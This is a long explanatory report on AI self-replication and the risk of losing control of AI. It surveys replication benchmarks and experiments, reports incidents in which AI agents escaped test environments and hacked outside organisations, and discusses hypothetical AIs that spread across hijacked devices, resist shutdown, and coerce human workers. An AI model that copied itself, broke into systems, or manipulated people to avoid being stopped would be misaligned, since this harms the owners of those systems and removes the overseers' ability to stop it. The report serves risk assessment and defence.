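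METR looked for an obstacle that would reliably prevent an AI from running on machines its makers do not control, and found no decisive one. It also thought the authorities would probably fail to find most of the copies if the agents were competent at hiding. But METR based these conclusions on argument, not experiment, and no model at the time was competent enough to try operating this way.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping them running for a long time. They tested five leading models, which succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per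 cent in 15 of the 20 families. The models had most trouble with passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

That score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time therefore scores just over 50 per cent, and in real life its failed attempts might alert someone. Success at separate tasks is also weak evidence that a model could complete the whole sequence. If it had a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time. The institute (AISI) thought the consequences of uncontrolled copying could range from a nuisance, such as a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

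### Copies that make copies

Palisade Research tested the stages together in May 2026. It set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba against computers in which its researchers had planted security flaws (Euronews, 2026). An agent succeeded if it broke into a machine and left a working model there, with the same instructions to continue. The best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, and each hop from one machine to the next took about 50 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

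Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in 81 per cent of attempts. Claude did not copy itself because Anthropic keeps its weights on servers the company controls, so it had no file of its own to send. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also installed Qwen, succeeding in 33 per cent of attempts. The models that did copy themselves were much smaller. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, and an earlier one with 122 billion succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent.

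Such a chain grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy has to attack just over three vulnerable machines, and at 6 per cent it has to attack 17. Claude's 81 per cent applies only to the first hop, because the Qwen copy it leaves behind has to make the next one.

Suitable machines would also be harder to find outside the laboratory. The smaller Qwen model ran on a single A100, an older data-centre processor, but most computers on the internet have nothing comparable. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who thinks moderate monitoring would make such copying harder, accepted that this was probably the first time a model had broken into a new server to copy itself there. He did not find it earth-shattering, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Live Science mentions a September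 2025 study in which researchers argued that a model's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

In June 2026, an academic team described an AI worm that worked out a different attack for each machine it met. The team built it as a prototype to help people prepare for such threats, according to *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives what appear to be the worm's results in his newsletter. It found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it in 53 per cent of those cases, and copied itself after 88 per cent of the successful exploits, so the whole attack worked about 37 per cent of the time. The team had made the copying step easier by supplying ready-made tools for it.

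None of these experiments included a defender trying to remove the copies. METR considered that situation in its review of the agents that four AI companies were using in February and March 2026. It judged that any rogue deployment those agents started could not have withstood a determined effort by the company to shut it down. According to Robert Wiblin on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic, found weaknesses the models could exploit but also found the models comically bad at parts of the job. METR's judgement was about agents on their maker's own machines, where the company has the advantage, and newer models may do better.

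### Anthropic's television boxes

In a study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices without a data centre. Both belong to the company's Frontier Red Team, which examines how people might misuse its technology or lose control of it. Sceptics had long argued that a model worth worrying about would be too large to move and could not find enough computing power.

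One experiment tested whether such devices could run a useful model. The researchers divided Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, among the fifteen television boxes. Each box had only 1 to 4 GB of memory, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, so none could hold the whole model. A model processes each token in a series of layers. Each box stored and ran two layers, then passed the result to the next box, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains.

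At the boxes' combined speed of 0.39 tokens a second, an answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, takes about 21 minutes. An agent has to write much more than that to do a job, because it must plan, issue commands, read the results and try again. A job of 100,000 tokens would take about 71 hours. Volný reports that the larger model took 71 to 150 hours just to set up a model on a new device, and a smaller one took 28 to 51 hours.

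The model also produces nothing unless all fifteen boxes are working. If each were on 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would be on together only 46 per cent of the time. A network of hijacked boxes would therefore need spares, and a way to switch to them whenever an owner turned a box off.

Another experiment tested whether a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from hobbyist boards to data-centre processors. When later runs had access to notes from earlier ones, its success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, although Volný gives a range of 61 to 84 per cent. The weights stayed the same throughout, which suggests that the model improved by using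 the notes rather than by becoming more intelligent.

The experiment on spreading used eight simulated Android devices in a closed network. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It copied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rather than itself, and stayed on its separate server. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the smaller models had a way to query a larger one for help but could not make meaningful use of it.

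The researchers also removed most of the difficulty of breaking in by using devices that required no password, so they call their result an upper bound on real-world success. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the company did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

Anthropic writes that the smallest model able to complete the whole sequence is still larger than the largest model the target devices can run. In October, the smallest model to complete it was GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, while the largest model the boxes had run together had 26 billion. GLM-5.2 takes up over 1 TB, so it would need at least 250 boxes with 4 GB each, or 1,000 with 1 GB, just to hold its weights. It would probably also run much more slowly than Gemma did.

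### How much a large network could do

The Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. Anthropic estimated that an AI with a botnet that large could run about 133,000 copies of the model, using fifteen devices for each copy. Volný reports that their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100 processors. Five ordinary AI servers contain that many processors, which would cost about $2,900 a day to rent at $3 an hour each.

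Criminals already steal far more computing than that. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes cases in 2026 where they used up victims' cloud computing and AI allowances, running up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day. Some victims lost as much as $1 million before they stopped the theft. The owner of a television box receives no such bill and may never notice a rogue AI running on it. The boxes might therefore be the better choice for an AI trying only to keep running, although one trying to gain power would do better with a stolen cloud account.

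Anthropic expects a small replicator to take roughly a day to double at first. At that rate, one copy would become 133,000 in about 17 days, after about 17 doublings. If each doubling took 150 hours, the longest setup time Volný reports, it would take about 106 days. Both figures assume that vulnerable devices never run out and that nobody removes any copies, but internet providers have cleaned up large botnets before.

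The company is also unsure what form AI replication would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the company's image of a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices. The study also mentions a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. The last resembles METR's 2024 scenario, and neither of these two models would depend on television boxes.

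### What the critics dispute

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey objects to Anthropic's use of "self-replicating". Bailey is a computer-security professor at Georgia Tech who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers. He argues that a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas each television box held only a slice of the model. He thinks a real AI botnet might instead install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, such a botnet would be easier to stop than Anthropic suggests, because people could disable many devices by finding the few machines that direct them.

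Bailey also doubts that adaptability is new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although its makers had to adapt it for each one. AI could take over that work, which he thinks would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without producing a new kind of attack. He doesn't think Anthropic convincingly demonstrated even this, but he expects self-replicating models to appear eventually.

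In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, pointed out that the capable model ran on separate servers and that the devices had deliberately weak security. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to AI regulation, uses his comments to argue that the company combined two unrelated experiments into one alarming story.

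These objections are fair, but Anthropic itself had disclosed the weak security and the separate server. The dispute is mainly over how much attention such a result deserves, and both sides have commercial interests in it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after publishing the study, and Shwartz Ziv works for a competitor. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic is more likely worried about recklessness at other AI companies than seeking publicity.

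The easy break-in is also fairly realistic. Volný reports that some off-brand boxes ship with much the same weakness as Anthropic's test devices, and Kimwolf had already exploited devices of this kind. The upper bound may therefore be close to the truth for the least secure products on the market, though not for well-secured phones or computers. The bigger problem is that the capable model stayed on a server, and nobody has demonstrated such a model running on the compromised devices themselves.

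Outside experts who took the study more seriously were also cautious. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm might improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after that summer's incidents but did not treat it as a prediction. She described the likelihood as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

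### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic predicted that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match "this capability level" by the end of 2026, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. The quoted phrase refers to what GLM-5.2 achieved in the simplified test, so the 2026 forecast could come true without any model spreading across real devices.

By the start of December, nobody had publicly reported a small model that could do this. La Nouvelle Tribune called the danger theoretical in November, and TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* says AI worms have been seen only in experiments. The forecast's deadline had not yet passed. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such model exists, because someone would have to repeat the test with the newest small models to find out.

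Palisade's results give some support to the trend, since the newer model it tested, with 27 billion parameters, did better than an older one more than four times as large. But every small model failed Anthropic's full test in October, and it is hard to predict from failures when the first success will come. Canal would have guessed summer 2027 as the time to be really worried, though he accepts that Anthropic may know more.

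### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers owned the machines that the models attacked. In 2026, AI agents also got into systems without the permission of the systems' owners.

IBTimes UK reported that most of the activity in July's attack on Hugging Face came from IM1, an internal OpenAI research prototype, and that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. They ran code on dozens of servers and gained access to some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI said that customer data and services were unaffected.

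Identifying the attackers took longer than noticing the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI noticed its side of the attack on 19 July and announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. A victim can see what an intruder does on its servers, but the machine running the AI may belong to someone else, who may not have noticed anything.

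The models stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and IBTimes UK does not mention weights among the things the agents took. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. It could not undo what they had already done, such as publishing the evaluation data. Any ordinary program they had left on someone else's server could also have kept running after they were stopped.

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment and hacked an outside organisation. None of the three organisations had noticed, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026). Anthropic later said that this search had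 missed some transcripts, and that it found a fourth incident in August, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

The fourth incident dated from January, and the company did not discover it for at least six months. Nothing suggests that the model left a copy behind, but a copy left in January would have had all that time before anyone started looking, which is far longer than even the slower growth estimate for Anthropic's replicator.

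Criminals can also run AI systems that their makers don't control. In November, Google described a server on which an AI system found security flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and launched attacks on its own. TechRadar reports that the system used several models, some in the cloud and others running locally. Google did not report that the system copied itself.

### Which degree, and for which model

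The experiments and the July attack differ in which model did the work and which model, if any, ended up on the other machine.

| Model doing the work | Model left on the other machine | Kind of machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | The same model | Test servers with planted flaws | 33 per cent of attempts |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | The same model | Test servers with planted flaws | 6 to 19 per cent of attempts |
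| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | Test servers with planted flaws | 33 per cent of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | Test servers with planted flaws | 81 per cent of attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Simulated devices without passwords | All eight devices in four of five trials |
| OpenAI's agents in July | None | Real company servers | Code run on dozens of servers |

Of the models in the table, only the two Qwen models reproduced themselves, at degree 1 and on servers that researchers had made vulnerable. The models that were best at breaking in left behind a weaker model or nothing. At degree 2, researchers have shown that cheap devices can share a model and that a large model can install small ones across a network, but no model has spread across such devices while running on them. No experiment at either degree has shown a copy surviving a serious attempt to remove it.

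The most capable models have an additional obstacle, because a copy of Claude or GPT could run elsewhere only if somebody, or the model itself, first stole the weights. GLM-5.2 doesn't have this obstacle because its weights are public. Its makers could add safeguards before publishing it, but Canal's company found in work with FAR.AI, a safety organisation, that almost any published method for removing such safeguards works. A capable AI may therefore be most likely to reach degree 1 through a person who downloads it, gives it tools and money, and later loses track of what it has started.

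## Whether AI could do without human labour

A copy of an AI that survived on a stranger's server would still depend on human labour for power and parts. That would change only at degree 3, where machines do this work themselves. Researchers have worked out much of what is needed to reach degree 3, and two writers have argued in detail about when it might be reached.

### If every human died

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts AIs as self-sufficient if they, with their chips, factories and robots, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She proposed this test in January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because people arguing over whether "artificial general intelligence" had arrived meant very different things by the term.

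To do without human labour, AIs would first have to keep themselves running, using robots to maintain the power stations and the grid, repair the buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. The AIs could then multiply for a while by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Once they could compress themselves no further, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing after that, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, manage the heat and pollution they produced, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

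If people still ran the power stations when they died, even an AI that knew how to do all this might not get robots to the stations in time. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies already automate their own work as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

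In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she measures progress by how much output an industry would lose without its human workers. So far the loss would always be 100 per cent, since even machines like combine harvesters need people to run them. She calls it "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all unaided, "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She expects AI research to go through all three before AI production does. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and the main remaining task would be to build enough robots. Her forecast for factories and mines therefore depends heavily on how well AI can automate research.

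### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks the AIs could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed every human in early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, sees less than a 10 per cent chance of such a population within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent. He therefore gives it more than a 40 per cent chance of happening between 20 and 50 years from now.

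Much of the disagreement in Cotra and Lee's discussion is about robots. Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful yet, and she suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better software would make existing designs useful, and the remaining problem would be making enough of them. If makers produced 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, after ten more years they would have made about 20 million in total. That just reaches the "tens of millions" of people that she guesses today's AI systems rely on.

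Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lasers and radar.

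Durability worries Lee at least as much. He says a typical prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Durability matters even more if nobody is left to do the repairs, because a population of robots can then maintain itself only if each robot does more repair work before it breaks than its own repair takes. The figure of 20 million also assumes that no robots wear out.

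Lee bases his forecast on machines that seemed ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and expected to see the robots everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks that once somebody has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

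He also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most jobs. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90 per cent of a task if a person puts the box of parts beside it. Across a whole economy, the leftover jobs are numerous and widely scattered. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over these jobs at around the same time. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because their makers trained them on a broad range of text, and she expects robots to gain physical skills in a similar way.

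The two also disagree about replacing the staff of chip plants, who have knowledge that isn't written down. Cotra thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could make up for lacking that knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Lee suspects that plants have already automated most of their routine work and employ people largely to handle problems. If so, replacing them would save salaries but might not produce many more chips. Collier and Cotra answer that the profit would come from building more plants, since TSMC cannot expand fast enough and other countries lack trained workers. Lee accepts that this would be profitable.

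Profit is a weaker reason to expect automation further up the supply chain. Collier pointed to the many components that go into the machines, materials and transport needed to produce a chip, where automation may bring in less money. A self-sufficient AI would need all of these components, including those whose makers had no good commercial reason to replace their workers.

In Cotra's other route, which doesn't involve humanoids, superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Bacteria show that microscopic machinery can multiply from common materials, though no bacterium runs an AI model. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but engineers are nowhere near building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can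 land on a branch. He thinks a very intelligent AI would probably find a way, though it might need a different technology that took decades to develop.

Lee and Cotra largely agree on what would change their minds. If cheap, reliable humanoid robots multiplied quickly, even with poor hands, Lee would conclude that his forecast had been too slow. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants somebody to map the whole chain and count how many people it needs, because her own figure is a guess.

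### The last few per cent

In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would make 100 tons of its own components a year. If every finished unit helped to build the next ones, output would pass a million tons a year after ten years.

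The design depends on what the engineers called closure, the ability of a factory to make everything it consists of. The factory must shape all its materials, generate its own power, control the whole process, and make enough of each part quickly enough. When designers find a part that the factory can't make, they add a machine to make it, but that machine has parts of its own. If each part brings in, on average, *m* further parts that the factory can't yet make, a list that began with *N* parts grows to *N* + *Nm* + *Nm*² and so on. The list never ends if *m* is 1 or more. Otherwise the total is *N* / (1 − *m*), so 10,000 parts become 20,000 if *m* is 0.5 but a million if it is 0.99.

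Human industry has closure, since it makes all its own machines. The NASA team saw no reason in principle why machines alone could not do the same, but noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. That question is still a large part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. A general-purpose robot would fill many gaps at once, but the machine economy would also have to make the robot's motors, sensors and batteries.

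Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a factory could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs. The rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, which are light but hard to make. An AI without human suppliers could not treat microelectronics as a minor import, because it runs on them.

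The team calculated that the factory could supply more than 90 per cent of the chemical elements it needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Supplying 100 per cent took far more soil, from 45 kilograms for a simple design with only 18 elements to almost 3,000 kilograms for the mix of 84 that American industry used. An AI that could redesign its machines to use fewer elements would therefore have a much easier task.

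A factory that can make 99 per cent of itself still needs outside supplies to grow and keep running. Suppose 1 per cent of a 100-ton factory must come from outside. Every copy needs a ton of imports, so growing from one factory to 1,024 takes 1,023 tons, about ten times the weight of the original. When the imports end, the factory can finish only as many copies as its stock allows. Existing factories keep going until an imported part breaks and there are no spares. If a machine needs a bearing that lasts two years and the factory has three spares, the machine stops after eight years. Weight is also a poor guide to importance, as a furnace may be useless without a controller chip that weighs a few grams. Engineers can sometimes design around a missing part, so the argument applies only to parts with no substitute.

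Human workers have been similarly hard to eliminate. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took part in the study, describe Japanese plans for an "unmanned" factory in which a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers. The robot maker Fanuc was about to open a plant where 100 supervisors would oversee robots making other robots "virtually without human intervention". The NASA team thought it "highly unlikely" that people would disappear from industry on Earth in the near term, because some jobs would prove harder to automate than expected. That prediction has held for more than four decades, which gives Lee some support. But the team was almost certain that full self-replication would come in the long run, and it was writing long before robots could learn from examples.

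### Living on old stock

An AI that failed Cotra's test, which requires it to multiply indefinitely, could still keep running on existing hardware until that wore out.

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, estimates from Meta's training of Llama 3 that about 9 per cent of data-centre GPUs fail each year. If every failure were permanent and nobody replaced any GPUs, a fraction 0.91*ᵗ* would remain after *t* years. Half would be gone after about 7.3 years, and 85 per cent after 20. A data centre that began with 100,000 GPUs would still have about 900 after 50 years, enough for more than a hundred eight-GPU servers.

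However, something would have to bring the surviving processors together. If a model needs all eight processors in a server and nothing can move them between servers, a single failure makes the whole server useless to it. If 9 per cent of processors fail each year, half the servers would be lost within 11 months. A few robots that could reliably swap parts would therefore keep the AI running much longer, even if robots were still far from able to run a chip plant.

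Estimates of the failure rate vary widely, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, counting failures of all kinds, many of them temporary. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that a working cluster lost only about 320 processor-hours in total to errors, optimistically assuming that staff could reset each processor separately. IBM reported that 2 to 5 per cent of its hardware failed each month, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that many of those failures needed vendor repair.

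Two other estimates come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a rate of 0.3 failures a year from it, although some of Titan's processors failed much earlier than expected. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses the best-cooled processors, more than 95 per cent of which survived three years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 processors, which date from 2020.

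| Evidence | Rate of failure | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled processors, from Goedecke | under 2 per cent a year | about 40 years |
| Meta's training run, from Shilov | 9 per cent a year | 7.3 years |
| H100, from Epoch AI | one per 50,000 hours | 4 years |
| Titan as a whole, from *GATE* | 0.3 a year | 2.3 years |
| IBM's clusters, from *ReviveMoE* | 2 to 5 per cent a month | 1.1 to 2.9 years |

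The times in the last column are calculated as if every failure were permanent and the failure rate never changed. Most of them are too short because some failures can be reversed. The 40 years, however, is far too long, because electronics fail more often as they wear out.

Titan also shows what happens when spare parts run out. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that its operators had replaced about 8,500 of its 18,688 processors by early 2017. Nvidia no longer made the part, so the operators couldn't replace them all and instead replaced those most likely to fail. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. An AI that couldn't keep its fans and pumps working would therefore lose its processors sooner.

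Data centres already handle many faults without people. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, examined repair tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 processors at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Software caused 46 per cent of the tickets, hardware 41 per cent, and the building or its environment 13 per cent. An AI might fix many of the software faults alone. When their warning system caught a fault, it typically did so 17 to 36 hours ahead, which gives an operator time to move the work elsewhere, but somebody still has to fix the machine. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 processors that recovered from most failures automatically, but whose broken machines waited mainly for outside technicians.

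If everyone died tomorrow, power cuts would probably stop nearly all of today's AI systems long before their chips failed. Coal and gas plants need regular fuel deliveries, and a grid needs operators to balance supply and demand. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, though those also wear out.

### People who would keep it going

An AI may not need to replace human workers if it can get enough of them to work for it. Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. She also finds it plausible that AIs could take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

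In the debate, she asked Lee about an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although running a whole society this way would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand. He hopes people would not put up with it. Dictators have forced whole populations to work, but they relied on loyal police and soldiers, and an AI would need human enforcers or armed robots.

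The more easily such an AI could replace workers, the more of them would have to refuse to work to stop it. Suppose a chip plant needs 20 engineers and only 25 people have the necessary skill. Six refusals would close it. Now suppose an AI can explain the job through an earpiece well enough for any of 1,000 local people to do it. Closing the plant would then take 981 refusals. An AI could therefore make itself harder to stop by learning what the experts know, even if it still needed just as many workers.

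Human labour is easiest to cut off when the AI pays for it. A technician who replaces a faulty processor for an unknown customer has no loyalty to that customer, and may stop after learning that it is an AI. The police or a bank could also block the payments. People whom the AI has persuaded are harder to stop, because they already know what they are helping and may hide it or repair what others break. Workers under threat might gladly stop if someone could protect them, but each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. If the AI holds their families hostage, outsiders may also hesitate to attack it.

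These arrangements would also leave traces. Cotra suggests asking how an AI that tried to take over soon would become self-sufficient, and then watching for the early steps. Today's systems are so far from managing alone that such an AI would have to start by hiring people, paying them and telling them what to do, and any of them might report it.

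## What people could do against an AI spread across the world's machines

If one of those workers did report the AI, the authorities would have somewhere to start looking. Their options would then depend on how far it had spread. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly easy to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers.

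Barnett and colleagues list several steps to try first. Investigators could trace copies through their internet addresses or through hidden marks in the text they write. Cloud companies, banks and freelance-work sites could check that every customer is a real person, which would make it harder for the AI to earn money and rent hardware. Governments could ask the public not to help it. These steps would work best against copies on rented servers. A copy on a hijacked television box needs no account with anyone, and for that case the researchers offer only ideas for further research, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

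Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 affects one data centre at most. Class 1 shuts down whole cloud regions, cuts networks or disables robots, and works only if the AI depends on equipment the authorities can reach. Class 2 shuts down power and production over wide areas. It would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so he would reserve it for an AI about to take power from humanity permanently.

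### How people fought earlier worms

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI from the world's computers, but people have been fighting self-spreading software for decades. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so at first it infected machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Estimates of the number of machines infected at its peak range from several million to about 15 million.

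Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of web addresses from the date and checked them for instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, and an alliance of companies and internet registries blocked the addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The makers then raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000. The alliance largely kept up, but the makers had also given infected machines a way to pass updates directly to one another.

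Blocking the orders sent to computers infected with the Conficker worm did not remove the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, even though the worm's makers had abandoned it. It also found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. If the number of infected machines fell from six million to one million by the same percentage each year, it halved every 2.3 years.

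Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, spread in 2016 by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. It took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak, then shrank to roughly 100,000 by February 2017. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which ran only in temporary memory, but another infected device could reinfect the restarted one within minutes. Mirai's three makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code, and other people were running their own versions.

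In both cases defenders had more success against the people giving the orders than against the software on the devices. An AI running on the devices would need no outside orders, so this kind of success would matter less. But internet providers had little reason to track down the last Conficker infections once the worm was harmless, and they would presumably try harder against a dangerous AI.

People would also have to repair the security holes that let the AI spread, which matters at least as much as removing its copies. If they cleaned 99 per cent of its devices but left the holes open, and the AI doubled about once a day, as Anthropic expects of a small replicator, it would be back to its old size in under a week.

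### A nuclear pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND examined three last resorts against a hypothetical AI that had spread around the world, could survive without human maintenance and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might take alone at short notice. This excluded cutting power to particular data centres, though he expects that to be an important part of any wider plan.

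The most destructive of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes far above the ground, and its radiation knocks electrons out of molecules in the air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a very brief, intense radio pulse that creates a voltage in any metal it reaches. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to the antenna. A slower pulse follows and can damage power lines and transformers.

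Buildings weaken the fast pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it tenfold, and concrete and masonry reduce it less. Large data centres may therefore be among the better-protected places, so the AI's most powerful hardware could survive while household electronics failed. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse. A 1962 US test 400 kilometres above the Pacific produced one that put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, but it reveals little about modern chips.

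The pulse would also take many warheads. Bigger bombs barely help, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain bomb size. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The upper atmosphere would need time to recover between them, and an AI could use the pauses to prepare.

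A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would deprive people of electricity, communications and computers, including those they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the pulse might weaken humanity more than it weakened the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. The pulse would make sense only if there were enough warheads, it destroyed enough hardware, it harmed the AI more than it harmed people, and no other country could retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met. If people know where the AI is, they can cut the power there with far less damage.

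### Shutting down the internet

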